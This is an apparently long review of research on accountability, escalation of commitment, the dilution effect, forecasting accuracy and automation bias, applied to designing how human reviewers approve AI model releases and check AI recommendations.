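The most detailed evidence comes from lower-level bank staff, whose work is closer to a reviewer's. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examines the internal records of a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer managed several companies and rated their credit risk every month, from 1 (safest) to 5. An officer who downgraded a company was therefore casting doubt on her own management of it. The bank's policy was to move a company to a different officer after about three years.

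Over the first two years of a relationship, officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. In the third year, as a handover approached, the optimism disappeared, and by the end of that year the gap in default rates between the two ratings was 28 percentage points. Ratings that a computer calculated from financial data showed no such pattern, so the companies had probably not changed.

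The improvement also appeared in relationships where the handover never took place, because officers became more candid when they expected a successor to look at their work. They had a career incentive to report bad news before a successor did. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15 per cent fewer companies, but the damage to her career was two to four times as great if her successor exposed the bad news. A successor who reported bad news in the first six months suffered no penalty. The newcomers' ratings predicted default as well as those the departing officers had given just before the handover, which suggests that newcomers were not inventing problems to look perceptive.

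The loan officers' judgement improved while they were still in their posts, whereas in the 1997 study the benefit came from replacing the person who had made the decision. This also complicates the claim that accountability after a decision entrenches it, because the officers were thoroughly committed to their companies and the prospect of a check by someone else still made their reports more honest.

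*Costs of Job Rotation* (2020) uses data on individual loans to argue that rotation can also hurt performance when the relevant information is "soft", meaning that others cannot verify it. In that case, if a loan fails after a new officer takes over, the bank cannot tell which officer was at fault, so both have less reason to work hard. The threat of exposure therefore works only if the successor can find a problem and prove when it arose.

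### Correcting, learning and assigning blame

An organisation may ask someone to explain a past decision in order to correct it, to learn how to decide better next time, or to work out who should bear the consequences. The escalation experiments are mainly relevant to correction, because they measured how much participants went on to invest in the course they had already chosen. They did not test how participants made new decisions of the same kind, so they cannot show whether people learn from explaining a failure. For example, a reviewer might stubbornly defend last year's approval but still read the next file more carefully.

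In two recent experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester examined how an earlier failure affects escalation in a later project. The effect depended on whether the earlier failure was persisting with a failing project or abandoning a promising one too early. A company that wants its reviewers to learn from experience would therefore need to tell them about systems they wrongly withheld as well as those they wrongly released, although the wrongly withheld ones are much harder to identify.

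The experiments cannot settle who deserves blame either, but in them the threat of blame is treated as a reason people fail to correct decisions. The loan officers faced a real version of that threat and kept bad news to themselves for as long as they could. This is an argument for deciding whether to continue before asking who was at fault, preferably in a separate meeting. That advice is an inference, because none of these studies compared separate meetings with combined ones. An organisation that follows it can still take account of how decisions turned out. Tetlock and Mellers describe a relevant argument for outcome accountability, that it can compensate people who suffered for an unpopular warning that proved correct.

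### Renewing the approval of an AI system

Suppose a reviewer approved an AI model in March and the approval comes up for renewal in September. Users have meanwhile reported that the model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. If the same reviewer refuses to renew, people may ask why she approved the model. She could instead say that such reports are rare, or that the next update will fix the fault. Either could be true, but she has a personal interest in believing it.

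The bank evidence favours giving the renewal to someone who did not approve the release. It also favours announcing this in March, because the loan officers became more candid when they knew a successor was coming. The original reviewer would then have a reason to record her doubts before someone else finds them. Researchers have not tested either measure on people who oversee AI, and the laboratory evidence on changing the decider is mixed. *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) examined this remedy in two experiments, and FORRT classes its replication of Staw as mixed.

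A new reviewer needs records she can check, such as the original test results and dated incident reports. If the reasons for the March approval exist only in her predecessor's memory, she cannot tell whether the predecessor missed the medical problem or it arose after an update. The predecessor should therefore still supply information, even though she no longer makes the decisions.

The new reviewer may also be too strict. Like the Indian chief executives, she would be answering for risks she did not take on and does not yet fully understand, and she can blame someone else for the March approval. If the model is useful, withdrawing it has drawbacks too, so the company should ask her to justify a refusal as carefully as a renewal. It could also agree in March on results that would lead to withdrawal, such as a certain rate of dangerous answers. That would avoid some of the argument over whether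 the reports are serious enough, but it would not help with a kind of failure that nobody had thought to measure.

The new reviewer will also have less freedom than a new chief executive. A bank's new head can change its lending policy, but a new reviewer may report to the same product manager who pushed for the release and is still committed to that decision. Once she renews the approval, she has a decision of her own to defend, so the company would need someone else for the next renewal. A small company might have only two people who can do the work, and by the third review each of them would have approved the system once.

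## Accuracy under accountability: irrelevant evidence and a forecasting tournament

Early notice improved predictions in the personality experiment, but extra thought does not always help, even when a reviewer has no earlier decision to defend. A release file may contain results that have no bearing on whether the model is dangerous, and a reviewer who tries to use everything in the file may do worse than one who skims it for the one result that matters.

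### Irrelevant facts about Robert and David

In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) gave 160 students descriptions of two people. The students predicted the grade average of Robert, a student, and how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser. Some read only relevant facts, such as that Robert studied 3 hours a week, or that he studied 31. Others also read that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80 per cent of raters had judged each of these details worthless for predicting grades.

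Earlier researchers had found that people make less extreme predictions when they see irrelevant details alongside relevant ones, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Tetlock and Boettger wanted to know whether accountability makes this effect worse. Before reading anything, half of their students learned that researchers would interview them afterwards about the information they had used. The other half believed that nobody could trace their answers.

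The table shows how far the average prediction was from a neutral answer, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and 6 on an 11-point scale for David. The experimenters told students to give these answers if they felt they had no useful information.

| Evidence | Robert, not accountable | Robert, accountable | David, not accountable | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
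| With irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With more facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| With facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Among accountable students, the irrelevant details cut the distance between the average answer and the neutral answer by about 82 per cent in both tasks. Among the other students, they cut it by 45 per cent in the Robert task and 38 per cent in the David task. Each figure in the table averages only 20 students, so the exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain, but the reduction was larger among accountable students in both tasks.

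Accountability made students respond more strongly to whatever they read, without making them any better at telling which of it was useful. When accountable students read only relevant facts, they did not give cautious answers, as they would have if they had just been playing safe. When they received additional facts that pointed the same way, they made more extreme predictions than the other students.

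Their written thoughts show how this happened. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third reasoned that someone who plays sports has plenty of energy and would do well. Among students given irrelevant facts, those who were accountable scored 2.10 for integrative complexity when they wrote about Robert, compared with 1.50 for the others. In both tasks, students who thought in more complex ways made weaker predictions, but complexity explained only part of the additional dilution.

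The students had early notice and did not know what their interviewers thought of Robert or David. A company could therefore follow the research on timing when designing its approval process and still make its reviewers more prone to this error.

### A dangerous model with good benchmark results

An invented example shows how the error could affect a release. Suppose that 10 per cent of models of a certain kind are dangerous, and that a safety test gives an alarming result nine times as often for dangerous models as for safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. If the test raises an alarm for 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones, it flags 90 of each. A reviewer who sees the alarm should therefore put the chance that the model is dangerous at 50 per cent. The same calculation in odds is:

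prior odds of 1 to 9 × 9 = 1 to 1

Suppose the file also shows that the model passed benchmarks in translation, school mathematics and summarising, and that dangerous and safe models each pass these 80 per cent of the time. Of the 180 flagged models, 72 dangerous and 72 safe would have passed, so the chance that the model is dangerous is still 50 per cent. A reviewer prone to dilution sees one alarm among several good results and settles on, say, 30 per cent. She has read each result correctly, and her written reasons may look balanced and thorough.

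In the experiment, irrelevant facts weakened favourable and unfavourable predictions about equally. In this example the error favours release, because most models are safe and a reviewer who gives a warning too little weight stays too close to assuming that this one is too. If a test were strongly reassuring, the same error could make her too reluctant to approve release.

A reader needs some knowledge to tell which results are irrelevant. A benchmark result is irrelevant to the estimate only if dangerous and safe models pass the benchmark equally often. Passing a hard programming test might even be evidence that a model is dangerous, if the danger is that it could help people break into computers. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to disappear when a detail was so remote that nobody could connect it with the question, such as methane storms on Jupiter. Benchmark results, by contrast,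 look as if they belong in a safety file, so a conscientious reader will try to find a use for them.

Tetlock and Boettger doubted whether dilution is always a mistake. In ordinary conversation people mostly say things that are relevant, so a student may reasonably assume that an experimenter who mentions tennis has a reason. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless reported that the effect did not appear once they had called this assumption into question. If they are right, an easy remedy would be to warn reviewers that some of the file is irrelevant. But Kemmelmeier reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007) and found at best weak support for this explanation. The evidence for the basic effect looks stronger. *The moral dilution effect*, which reports four studies with 2,535 participants, found that irrelevant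 details made people judge both good and bad actors less extremely, though this does not confirm that accountability magnifies the effect.

A company should probably not rely on a warning alone. Before the tests, it could ask someone to decide which results are relevant to each danger, and then leave the other results out of the section on that danger. Nobody appears to have tested this with people who review AI systems.

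### The forecasting tournament

Participants in the experiment could not learn from their mistakes about Robert or David. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) instead studied ten months of predictions about real events, made in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The main experiment's 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could revise their probabilities until a question closed.

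The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Suppose she gives a 75 per cent chance that an event will happen and a 25 per cent chance that it will not:

- If it happens: (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125
- If it does not: (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong forecast scores 2, and anyone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. The rule also rewards honesty, because a person who believes the chance is 75 per cent can expect her best score by saying so.

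Everyone in the main experiment took the same 90-minute course in forecasting, and learned at the end of it what they would answer for. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

- The outcome group answered only for accuracy.
- The process group answered for how they worked. Half of their score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written reasons.
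- The hybrid group answered for both, with equal weight.

Another group, on a separate platform, was not accountable to anyone. The table gives the Brier score of each group's pooled forecast, the average of its members' probabilities. The last column shows how often readers revised a forecast after seeing a group's written reasons.

| Accountability | Brier score of pooled forecast | Readers who revised |
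|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | not measured |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |

The largest gap in the table is the hardest to interpret. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the group without accountability was not well matched with the others. It had no training, but this probably mattered little, since untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27. It also received no feedback, and people who never learn how their forecasts turned out may improve less whether or not they are held accountable.

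The comparison between outcome and process accountability is more trustworthy because the researchers assigned people at random. The outcome group's advantage was modest, at 0.23 standard deviations for the pooled forecasts. Among individuals, it was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers used a different measure of error. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions that opened early in the season, and the outcome group moved ahead on later ones, so an hour-long laboratory experiment would have missed the difference.

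The process group's result is odd, because forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate in all three groups. One would expect a group rewarded for good habits to benefit most. Perhaps forecasters followed the guidelines partly because they were already thinking well, and rewarding these habits made them more common without improving people's thinking. Chang and colleagues concede that better guidelines, or more detailed feedback on how people applied them, might have produced a different result.

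Process accountability did help other people. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after reading reasons from the process and hybrid groups. When readers revised, they became more accurate 85 per cent of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the reasons. A deployment reviewer who works alone might therefore lose little if nobody reads her reasons, but a red-teamer whose findings have to convince somebody else might lose more.

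Everyone in the tournament learned the rules before their first scored forecast, so it did not compare early notice with late notice. Its results can help decide what reviewers should be held accountable for, but not when they should be told.

### Simple and complex tasks

Researchers often support the usual preference for process accountability by citing a 1996 experiment by Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, in which participants judged other people's attitudes. Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence that outcome accountability reduces complex thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling him how to do it. But according to Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, their work also showed that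 people who answer for their process use irrelevant information more often, much as Robert's accountable judges did.

The advantage of process accountability may depend on the task. de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people judged something from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when the right answer was a weighted sum of the cues, but not when the cues interacted. They suggest that process accountability helps people work out how much each cue counts, which is no use if a cue's meaning depends on the others.

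Both kinds of task occur in safety reviews. If a model gives bad advice on both medicine and law, a reviewer can more or less add the two risks together. But skill at hacking and unsupervised internet access may each be tolerable alone and dangerous together, and scoring them on separate lines of a form could lead her to miss the danger.

Hoffmann and colleagues found no effect on accuracy in either kind of task. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The correct answer came from a formula that multiplied some of these features together. One group had to explain 20 of its 250 practice judgements well enough for someone else to reproduce them. This group was no more or less accurate than the others, and the data were about five times more likely if explaining made no difference than if it did.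 A second experiment, in which the features were added together, had the same result. The only effect of explaining was that people were less confident in the judgements they had to explain.

The two sets of results may be compatible. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with not having to explain anything. Perhaps, in simple tasks, outcome accountability makes people less accurate and process accountability has no effect.

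Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments, including the tournament. Overall they found no significant difference. When they split the experiments by difficulty, outcome accountability did better in complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability did better in simple ones, by 0.96. This looks like a tidy solution, but there are good reasons to distrust it:

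- Only three experiments counted as simple. One of them asked people to think up ideas for new products, which received the lowest possible rating for complexity.
- Results still varied enormously within both groups, so complexity left most of the disagreement unexplained.
- The analysis leaves out the experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, because its article did not report enough data.
- The list of experiments gives a computer simulation exactly the same group sizes as the tournament, 207 and 215, which looks like a copying error. The sizes listed add up to 1,362 people, but the article reports 1,080.

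van Rinsum (2020), in *How to improve project funding decisions*, provides a further counterexample. He and his colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they decided which projects to fund, a fairly complex financial task, and a focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes. He too warns that process accountability could overload people with information and draw their attention to unimportant details.

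### Scoring reviewers when serious harm is rare

The tournament favoured people who learned from results and gave them many results to learn from. Forecasters in the outcome group received an accuracy score about three times a month, on questions with clear answers. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. Release decisions differ from the tournament's questions in at least three ways that matter for scoring.

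Serious harm is rare. Suppose a company releases 100 models and one causes a disaster. A reviewer who gave every model a zero chance of disaster scores 2 on that model and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.020. A much more useful colleague gave a 20 per cent chance to five models, including the harmful one, and zero to the others. Her average is 0.016. The scores barely differ, and the difference depends on a single event. In a year without a disaster, the first reviewer would have a perfect score and the second would seem too cautious. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about weather forecasters in Phoenix, Arizona, who can be right almost every summer day by predicting no rain.

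Harm may also appear late. Tetlock and Mellers ask whether an expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would collapse within ten years, but not within five, deserves blame for the error or praise for coming closer than most of her colleagues. It is similarly hard to judge a reviewer who warned that a model would cause trouble within six months if the trouble comes after fourteen months.

The decision also affects what happens. If a reviewer predicts serious harm and the company withholds the model, nobody finds out whether she was right. Tetlock and Mellers call a warning that prevents the event it predicts a self-negating prophecy. A company that judges reviewers only by harm after release would give a perfect record to someone who never approved anything. If it also counted every delayed launch as a failure, it might push reviewers towards approval without improving their judgement.

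In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers explain this last danger with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before raising an alarm. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a reviewer stops 6 of these along with 5 safe ones. After a public scandal she demands less evidence, and stops 9 dangerous models and 25 safe ones. She catches more dangerous models, but she may be no better at telling them from safe ones. After complaints about the delays, she could easily go back to demanding more evidence. Tetlock and Mellers think American intelligence agencies were caught in such a cycle, as critics blamed them first for missing the attacks of September 2001 and then for seeing weapons in Iraq that did not exist.

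A company could still judge reviewers partly on outcomes. It could ask them to forecast smaller events that happen often and soon, such as whether outside testers will get past a certain safeguard within 30 days of release, and compute Brier scores for those forecasts. For rare disasters, the company has little choice but to judge how the reviewer reached her decision. The tournament gives some support to combining the two, since individuals in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those who answered only for outcomes, and their reasons were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. Nobody has tried this on people who approve AI models, though, and skill at forecasting small failures may not carry over to large ones.

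### How people game each kind of accountability

People can look good without doing good work under either system, and a mixture would also make this harder. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company Heinz whose bonuses depended on their division's earnings rising every year. The managers produced steady growth by adjusting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at a cost to the company. Intelligence analysts who answer for accuracy could take on more easy questions, reclassify errors as "almost right", or keep useful information from colleagues who compete with them. A red-teamer whose bonus depends on the number of flaws she finds could likewise report twenty trivial flaws instead of pursuing a hard one.

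People can also game process accountability. Analysts can focus on convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous, and reviewers can go easy on each other's work, expecting the same in return. Supervisors may also rate an analyst's reasoning more highly when they agree with the conclusion.

Vague language protects people under both systems. If a report says that a model "could pose some risk in certain settings", no outcome can prove its writer wrong. Tetlock and Mellers note that readers interpret words like "might" and "likely" as very different probabilities, and recommend numbers instead. They also want people to specify in advance what evidence would change their minds. A reviewer who writes "15 per cent, and above 30 if outside testers get the same result" has made a claim colleagues can check. Committing to a position brings a risk of bolstering, but she has named the conditions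 under which she would have to give it up.

Some banks combine the two kinds of accountability by limiting the risks that traders may take and rewarding profits made within those limits. A trader who breaks the limits can lose her job even if she makes a large profit. The equivalent in a release review would be holding someone responsible for approving a model without reading the test results, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

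Tetlock and Mellers think that which of the two systems people prefer depends partly on trust. Critics of large companies tend to see their equal-opportunity procedures as a façade and demand figures on whom they hire, while critics of state schools distrust the teachers and demand test results. Reviewers may take a new accuracy score as an accusation, so it would help if the company explained that it wants to find out which methods work.

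Intelligence agencies have rated how well analysts follow agency standards for years, and Tetlock and Mellers proposed checking whether the analysts with the best ratings also make the most accurate forecasts. An AI company could run the same check if it kept both its process ratings and its reviewers' short-term forecasts. If the ratings were unrelated to forecast accuracy, the company would know that it needed to revise its idea of a well-reasoned approval.

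## People who check automated advice

A person who oversees an AI system often has to check a verdict that another machine has already produced. Automation bias can cause two kinds of error here. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and an error of commission when she follows wrong advice without checking it or despite better evidence against it.

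The standard example of commission is a 1992 flight-simulator study, which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) discuss in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* An electronic checklist advised crews to shut down an engine that appeared to be on fire, although the other instruments showed that the second engine was in worse condition. Three-quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those with a paper one.

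### What an automated aid does to attention

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied both errors in a research programme for NASA. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students did a computer task based on parts of a pilot's work. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

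The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of these six, while students with it missed 2.44. On six other occasions, the aid gave recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its directives were correct about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still obeyed it when it was wrong, so knowing that a machine makes mistakes evidently does not lead people to look for them.

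Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it. A company that looked only at average accuracy could easily overlook that its reviewers had become much worse at catching what the tool missed, and those cases may matter most in a safety review.

### Accountable for accuracy or for speed

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a similar flight task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. They told one group of students beforehand that they would have to justify their overall performance. Three other groups had to justify the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they kept the marker on the target, and a fifth group did not have to justify anything. Students who had to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors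 of both omission and commission. Those who had to justify their speed or tracking did not show the same reduction.

So accountability directed effort towards whatever people had to answer for. A reviewer whose manager asks each week how many files she has cleared is accountable in the ordinary sense, but this gives her no reason to doubt the machine's advice and some reason to accept it quickly. The task also suited accountability unusually well, because the instruments were always right and anyone who looked at them found the correct answer. Extra attention could not lead students into error, the way it did when they looked for meaning in Robert's tennis.

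Every accountable student learned of the duty before starting, so the experiment does not compare early notice with late notice. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published study of accountability among people who work with automation. In that study, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among accountable students.

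*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports an experiment in which forty people managed resources alongside an AI partner. Half expected an interview about their strategy, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting their data. Those who expected an interview took longer over their decisions and shared more with the AI. Their own scores were lower and their partner's were higher. The difference may have come partly from a feeling of being watched. People can respond to accountability by becoming more accommodating towards a machine, which helps in a cooperative game but could be a fault in someone whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

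### Pilots who felt accountable

Professional pilots are a better comparison than students for people who approve systems for a living. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more often and made fewer errors.

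That finding is a correlation, because the researchers could randomly assign which pilots were held accountable but not which pilots felt accountable. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments. A pilot could also describe herself as accountable because she has checked everything. The researchers made the comparison only after the planned one had failed, which increases the risk of a chance result. The title of an early conference paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), suggests that accountability itself reduced the errors, but the paper's results also rest on how accountable people felt.

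It is less clear why the imposed duty had no significant effect. One plausible reason is that airline pilots already answer to their employer, the regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's request for an explanation adds little. The same may be true of an experienced deployment reviewer. But a non-significant result does not rule out an effect, and the study does not show whether a more demanding audience would have changed the pilots' behaviour.

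### Warning people of errors or telling them they are responsible

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, came close to testing whether strengthening people's feeling of accountability makes them check more. They used a simulated AI system for choosing job applicants. Their 93 participants, nearly all students, played human-resources staff. For each of two jobs, they had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

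A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. A third group read that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasoning. The third group's instructions are an example of pre-decisional accountability in the sense used here. Software recorded what each participant opened.

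| Average | Control | Warned of errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct applicants out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct applicants out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, warned participants opened significantly more detailed pages than the control group, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. In the second task, the significant differences were in how they used transcripts of interviews with a chatbot, but the planted errors could not be found in those transcripts. Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on any measure of checking.

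Participants in the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 in the control group). But the software recorded no reliable increase in what they opened. This suggests that an organisation can get people to say they feel responsible without changing what they do. It does not refute the pilots' result, because the researchers counted the pilots' errors instead of relying on their word.

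The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the first task, the responsibility group opened about two more of the detailed pages than the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from four fewer to eight more. The control group opened eight, so the true effect could be anything from halving the checking to doubling it. The demand for accountability was also mild. Participants expected to answer questions about their reasoning, but nobody told them who would read the answers, or whether that person would be well informed and care about accuracy. Lerner and Tetlock include both qualities in their conditions for self-critical thought.

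Neither message significantly improved the choices, but most people already got at least four out of five right, which left little room for improvement. Across the whole sample, people who checked more chose better applicants, so extra checking might have helped on a harder task. The warned group rated its own decisions significantly higher than the control group rated theirs. Part of this difference arose because the questionnaire counted checking as a sign of quality, but a company could also overestimate a warning's effect if it judged the warning by how confident its reviewers felt afterwards.

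### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly required some people to justify accepting or rejecting a language model's advice and measured whether they became better at telling good advice from bad. A registered trial, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, comes closest. It began in October 2025 and is due to end in December 2027. Participants forecast demand for a product from two numbers, with or without an AI tool. The researchers vary how much participants trust the tool and whether they are accountable for its errors.

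*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. An incentive differs from a duty to explain, as the earlier experiments on overconfidence suggested, but the result is still worrying for release reviews, where "the tests do not settle this" is often the right answer. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested reflective questions, which are closer to asking for reasons. The questions prompted people to think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

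Showing people an AI's reasoning can make them more likely to follow its wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI. Written reasoning from the AI significantly increased their reliance on its wrong suggestions (partial eta squared 0.086, conventionally a medium effect), but highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect (0.005). When the AI gave only a label, both tutors and people recruited online often followed its wrong suggestions, with over-reliance rates of 66 and 76 per cent respectively.

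*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted studies by whether they had found automation bias. All four that had not found it used experts on tasks that fitted their real work. Many of the studies that had found it used online workers on tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts on familiar tasks showed much weaker bias. This may explain some of the alarming laboratory results, but the survey compared only 13 studies, which also differed in other ways, and the airline crews who shut down the wrong engine were experts doing their own job.

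Measuring success is a further problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time, found that different ways of presenting advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they distinguished correct from flawed advice. If a new approval form made reviewers reject more of an AI's verdicts, the company would not know whether they had become better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. To find out, it would have to count separately how often they overrode wrong verdicts and right ones.

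### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

A reviewer who forms a view before seeing an AI's recommendation has something to compare it with. The best-known evidence for this procedure comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises their work as showing that making people decide first reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust designs that don't require it. Reviewers may therefore resist the procedure or find ways around it, for instance by entering a careless first answer to get to the AI's.

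Later results are mixed. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared showing an AI's advice from the start with three ways of delaying it. People could ask for the AI's answer, ask for its rating of how similar two faces were, or see its answer only if it contradicted their own. None of the three significantly improved overall performance. People who chose not to ask for the AI's answer did better on the cases the AI got wrong and worse on the cases it got right. Those who asked became more likely to follow the answer, whether or not it was correct, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

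Working independently thus protects a reviewer from the machine's errors but deprives her of some of its correct answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and recorded whether they switched their answers after receiving AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment counted only errors of commission, so it did not test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to flag. Even so, a company should not assume that its reviewers' main weakness is trusting AI too much.

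Recording a first judgement can also commit a reviewer to it, which risks the bolstering seen in the 1989 experiment on political opinions. If her first verdict goes straight to the safety committee, she may defend it even when the AI has found a real flaw. It might be safer for her to write down which results worry her and how likely she thinks serious harm is, and to keep that note private until she has seen the AI's verdict. Nobody appears to have tested whether this avoids the problem.

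Deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation helps a reviewer less if she sees only the evidence the AI selected. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 test conversations, picks out 40 and recommends release. A reviewer who reads the 40 and decides before opening the recommendation is not swayed by it, but she still relies on the AI's choice of what to read. If the AI overlooked a dangerous conversation, she will commit an error of omission however independently she judges the 40. To guard against this, she could read a random sample of the conversations the AI left out.

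People who check AI advice also need enough time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found that people shifted their judgements towards the AI's advice, and did so more under time pressure.

### Requiring reasons only for overrides

Requiring a written reason only when someone departs from the machine's advice makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Many organisations would still find this rule natural, because overrides are unusual and unusual decisions seem to need explaining.

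The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose that being right is worth 10 points to a reviewer, being wrong is worth nothing, and writing a reason costs her 4 points of time and trouble. She thinks there is a probability p that the machine is wrong:

- If she agrees, she can expect 10 × (1 − p).
- If she overrides, she can expect 10 × p − 4.

Overriding is better for her only if p, the chance that the machine is wrong, is above 0.7. If she didn't have to write a reason for overriding, she would override whenever p was above 0.5. So if she thinks the machine has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, she will still agree with it. If she also loses 4 points for writing a reason when she agrees, the two deductions cancel out and the threshold returns to 0.5.

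The best available evidence for this concerns effort in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction required extra effort. Writing a justification also takes effort, and it could deter corrections more strongly because it exposes the reviewer to scrutiny. A reviewer who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong has her name and mistaken reason on file, whereas a reviewer who wrongly agrees can point out that the machine made the same mistake. When the company has bought the tool and recommends it, agreeing is also the position her audience is most likely to accept, which is another reason to expect agreement under the acceptability heuristic.

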